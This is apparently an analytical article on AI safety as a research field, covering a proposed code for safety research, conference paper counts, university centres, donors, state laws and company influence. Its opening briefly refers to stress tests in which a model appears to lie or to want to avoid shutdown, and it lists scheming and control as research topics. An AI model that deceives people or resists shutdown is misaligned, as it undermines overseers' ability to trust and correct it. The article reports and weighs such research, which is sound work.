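He is right about stress tests, but a single failure does not show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, which readers of an alarming headline usually want to know. The argument about words is harder to settle, because lying normally means saying something you believe is false. Researchers could make progress by checking whether a description such as "the model wants to avoid shutdown" predicts the model's behavior in new situations, including much less dramatic ones.

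### A proposed code

Navaie has proposed a code of eight principles for the whole field. Researchers would publish their plans and data, report failures, match their claims to their evidence and have an independent team try to break any major safety result. They would also preserve their materials, invite hostile testing, keep a list of what they do not know and state what a result does and does not imply for decisions. Requirements would be light for exploratory work, and the full set would apply to claims used to justify releasing a system. Researchers could withhold dangerous details if a committee recorded its reasons.

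The code would separate good safety research from bad by method rather than by subject or membership. That could help outsiders check a claim without knowing or trusting the people who made it.

The evidence for the code is still thin. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim, while nine discussed their limitations. With so few papers, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the average was at least 0.75 out of 2 in three of the four groups in the article's table. A second person scored only three of the papers. Navaie presents this as a test of whether people can apply the code, not of whether it makes research more reliable.

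Getting people to adopt the code may be harder. A company that paid for hostile checks of its own work would lose time to competitors that did not. Navaie suggests that conferences require the checks, that funders set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety budgets for them, and that regulators refer to the code. But a conference can enforce such a rule only if enough authors are willing to comply, and the organisers of one computer security workshop could not even get most authors to state their hypotheses.

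## AI safety's position in universities, companies and government in 2026

Conferences that adopted Navaie's code could apply it to many papers. Silva and Oduro looked for AI safety research among 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of that year's total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Safety's share rose 13-fold while the conferences nearly tripled in size. Most of the rise came after 2023, when the share was only 1.5 percent. AI ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers.

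### What counts as a safety paper

These figures depend on a narrow definition. Silva and Oduro counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because AI companies use it in their safety rules, and they put most work on making ordinary models reliable in a separate category. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, used a much broader definition that included algorithmic fairness and gender bias. It found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Roytburg and Miller also defined safety broadly. When Silva and Oduro reclassified 1,882 of the papers Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety research, only 27 percent met the narrower definition.

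The first of Silva and Oduro's two language models sorted the papers into ethics, safety, reliability or other machine learning, with instructions to choose ethics or safety if in doubt. The second read the 3,172 safety candidates more closely and kept the 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other goal. As a check, Silva and Oduro gave samples to a model from a different family. Its labels matched 98 percent of the first-stage decisions but only 85 percent of the second-stage ones, and chance would have produced much of the second-stage agreement. One of the two researchers then read the disputed papers and agreed with the original label in 29 of the 34 second-stage cases.

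Errors of this size cannot explain a 13-fold rise, but they could easily reverse safety's lead of 69 papers over ethics. The lead also depends on counting interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as safety. Silva and Oduro did so if the work gave general insight into how models reason, even when the researchers had studied only a toy model. Interpretability and the monitoring of models made up about a third of the safety papers in 2025. Without them, safety would have had about 865 papers, far fewer than ethics. At the seven mainstream conferences on machine learning and language processing, safety led by 1,255 papers to 836, but without interpretability and monitoring the two would be about level.

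### Which parts reached the mainstream

Computer scientists are absorbing AI safety, judging by the share of its papers that appear in mainstream venues. The seven mainstream conferences published 97 percent of the safety papers from all six years. Safety articles also averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, according to ETO, although these averages do not show which disciplines the citations came from.

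The absorption is selective, however. Three topics account for 72 percent of the safety papers: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to follow human intentions. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or "control" (limiting the damage from a model that may be trying to cause harm), although these are the dangers that people in the field talk about most in public. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, stayed about the same size, going from six papers out of 34 to about eight out of 1,282. Silva and Oduro report that it "almost disappeared", but they are referring to its share of safety papers, which fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent as the other branches grew.

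Reviewers may not be responsible for the shortage of papers on catastrophe. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops and company reports, where researchers who study scheming and control often publish. Their count shows which safety topics are common at large conferences, but not whether those conferences rejected papers on the others.

### University posts, centres and degrees

Academics used to be much less welcoming. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer in 2025 that until recently most of them considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. She also said the subject had become "super, super hot". Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much of the field. The article criticises the community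 its funder supports, so the funding does not seem to have made the coverage favourable.

Some universities now use "AI safety" in the names of posts and centres, but they mean different things by it. The University of York's *Lecturer in AI Safety*, a 2025 job advertisement, placed the post in a computer science group with a long record of assessing the safety of complex systems. Newcastle University's *The Centre for AI Safety* describes a centre for autonomous systems in healthcare, vehicles, manufacturing and energy. Both treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, which had university posts long before work on superintelligence did. Carnegie Mellon University's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* describes a centre, funded by Coefficient Giving, that is closer to the narrower field of AI safety, where researchers try to anticipate problems that today's systems do not yet have.

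The largest new centre is probably the one at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). In January 2026 SUNY announced a $30 million gift from donors led by a former student, Tom Secunda, and $25 million from the state (*Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center*). The centre officially opened in November with more than 80 researchers (Telecompaper, *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*). They will test the most advanced AI systems independently and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). They will study questions such as whether people can manipulate a system and whether it compromises privacy, so the centre will define safety broadly (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). Its interim co-director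 is Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's head of research (Keswani, 2026, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*).

Universities seem quicker to create degrees in neighbouring subjects than in AI safety itself. The University of Leeds scheduled an MSc in AI ethics and society for September 2026. The University of Oxford's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc to prepare future leaders* announced a degree in law, governance and AI that will take its first students in 2027–28. Either degree could include a good deal of AI safety, but under another subject's name and taught by that subject's teachers.

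Most full-time work in the field is still outside universities. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 400 in total in 2022. About 130 of the 600 were in university groups. The figures are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and one reader suspected that the true number was 50 to 100 percent higher. The analysis also lists university groups that have closed, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2005–2024).

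Many more people write safety papers than work on safety full time. In *What holds AI safety together?*, doctoral students in social science mapped 200 well-known papers from 2015 to 2025 and found 1,815 co-authors from 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the most papers, but elite universities were better connected to other institutions. Authors who had worked at several institutions were under 10 percent of the total but made up most of the best-connected group. This is partly because an author's moves between institutions usually show up only across several papers, and authors with more papers tend to have more connections anyway. The students also chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists that people in the field recommend, so they may have missed researchers whom others in the field ignore.

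### Forums, a conference and training programmes

AI safety also has its own venues. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), founded in 2024, holds an annual conference for researchers from both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller published their study of the division between the two fields in its 2026 proceedings. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey participants at the conference because, unlike FAccT and AIES, it attracts many technical safety researchers. About 71 percent of all participants worked in academia, a much higher share than in the headcount, probably because academics have more reason to attend conferences and answer surveys.

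The older venues are web forums. Researchers post results on LessWrong and on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where readers respond within days. To join the Alignment Forum, newcomers, even those with jobs in alignment, have to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. This is a form of peer review, but the judges all belong to the community, and an outside specialist has little reason to spend months earning a place.

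Training programmes do some of what graduate schools do. The best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Its applications grew about 20-fold in three years, and by 2025 it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Student groups recruit people even earlier. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles that year, which they call an outlier. The field can therefore recruit without controlling any departments. But applications measure only how many people want to enter the field, and they could keep rising even if there were few permanent jobs.

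### A few large donors

Much of the money behind these programmes comes from a small group of donors linked to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for very powerful AI. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research.

Grant-makers can influence which topics are popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge in mechanistic interpretability research "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grant-makers close to them. Saphra and a co-author had joked in 2024 about why academics took the subject up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count, so if Hendrycks is right, some of the best evidence that universities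 accept AI safety also reflects the preferences of a few grant-makers and one company.

Other sources of funding are growing. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers computing power worth $50 million a year for five years (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). That is about half of what Coefficient Giving was spending each year, but computing power does not pay salaries. Nvidia also earns its money from the companies whose systems the researchers will study. Canada's government-backed safety programme is funding four projects in a British-led international programme on alignment, at up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A lasting public programme is one of the signs of a separate field, but these grants are small.

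### Government demand

Governments need people who can test AI systems, and some have hired them directly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the UK's AI Security Institute had about 75 staff in 2025, the European AI Office 50 and the American institute ten. The American institute began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name omits "safety", but officials there still wanted the field's expertise. Their head of safety in 2025 was Paul Christiano, who had founded a leading alignment organisation.

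New York, California and Illinois have written some of the field's practices into law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from November 2026, describes the New York and California laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from July, describes the Illinois law.

| State | In force from | What large AI developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
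| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Meet similar requirements and, from 2028, pass through an independent audit every year |

A safety framework is a company's plan for deciding when a system is too dangerous to release without more protection. Silva and Oduro note that most companies' frameworks cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. The laws therefore create demand for skills that researchers seldom publish on at the large conferences. A computer science department that hires by counting conference papers could end up with many interpretability researchers and nobody who can audit a company's tests for biological weapons risk.

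Illinois's audits are the closest equivalent to the rules that gave bioethicists a permanent place in hospitals, because companies will need them every year regardless of donor funding. But the law does not guarantee the work to AI safety researchers. Accounting firms and computer security companies already audit large businesses and could hire a few specialists. Independent auditors may also be hard to find. For example, the founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, came from the leading AI companies. Governments are also starting small. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

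### Joining machine learning or staying apart

People who want AI safety to become an ordinary part of machine learning say that outsiders would catch mistakes. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. An article in Transformer adds that credentials and peer review, though slow, earn scientists much of the public's trust. Members of a small group who fund, employ, befriend and sometimes date one another can also mistake agreement for evidence.

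The usual argument for independence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Publishing is slow, but researchers can post a result at once and still submit it for review, as most of machine learning does. Krueger once asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. These are reasons of convenience, and the first illustrates their isolation from other researchers.

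A better reason for some independence, given by Carnegie Mellon's centre, is that researchers who study only today's systems may miss the dangers of later ones. Silva and Oduro's count supports this worry. Reviewers can check an experiment on an existing chatbot much more easily than an argument about a system that does not exist, so a field absorbed into the mainstream would probably produce more such experiments and fewer such arguments. A separate institute or grant programme could protect work on future systems without keeping all safety researchers out of the mainstream. AI safety already works partly this way. The co-authorship study describes it as a "trading zone", where companies, universities and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but keep their own rules.

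The main reason to expect decline is the comparison with ape language research, which lost its funders after a sceptical study. Summerfield and colleagues offered the comparison as a warning rather than a forecast. Companies could also lose interest in particular topics. In 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, just as many students were training for it. Safety could also grow more slowly than work on making AI more capable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that technical safety staff increased by 21 percent a year, while a reader put the growth in people working on capabilities at 30 to 40 percent. But safety's share of conference papers is rising, and the new laws would keep some demand for safety testing even if donors left.

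### Company staff, short-lived results and AI researchers

Few established fields have depended as heavily as AI safety does on the companies they study. In the 2025 headcount, about 90 of the 600 technical safety workers were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Readers thought the figure of 90 was too low, and the headcount's author agreed that it might be. These companies control access to their best models and pay far more than universities do. A typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

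Employers can also decide what researchers publish. OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about publication around 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. Staff therefore avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Neither was named in print, and they may have had grievances, but fairness researchers at Google had a similar dispute over a paper in 2020. AI fairness, however, had a much larger base in universities than AI safety.

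Results in AI safety also go out of date unusually fast. A company may replace a chatbot before a conference has reviewed a paper about a fault in it, whereas a biologist may spend six years on a doctorate before publishing anything important and still be able to study the same organism. Topics change almost as quickly, with work on attacking, testing and constraining models rising from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025. This makes a university career harder to plan, since a tenure committee might have to judge work on systems that nobody has used for years. Methods last longer than findings about a particular model, so academics have good reason to concentrate on them.

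AI systems are also doing a growing share of the research, including research about AI safety. Silva and Oduro, for example, used AI to go through a set of papers whose abstracts would have taken one person about 29 weeks to read, at one a minute for 40 hours a week. They also used Anthropic's Claude to find related work, edit their text and help review their code and results. If this continues, the number of people in the field will be a poorer measure of how much research it can do, and donated computing power will matter more.

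The same help makes mistakes harder to notice. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that comparing two models could not reveal papers that both misclassified in the same way. Researchers who use one AI system to judge whether another is safe have the same problem, and a shared mistake could hide a dangerous fault.
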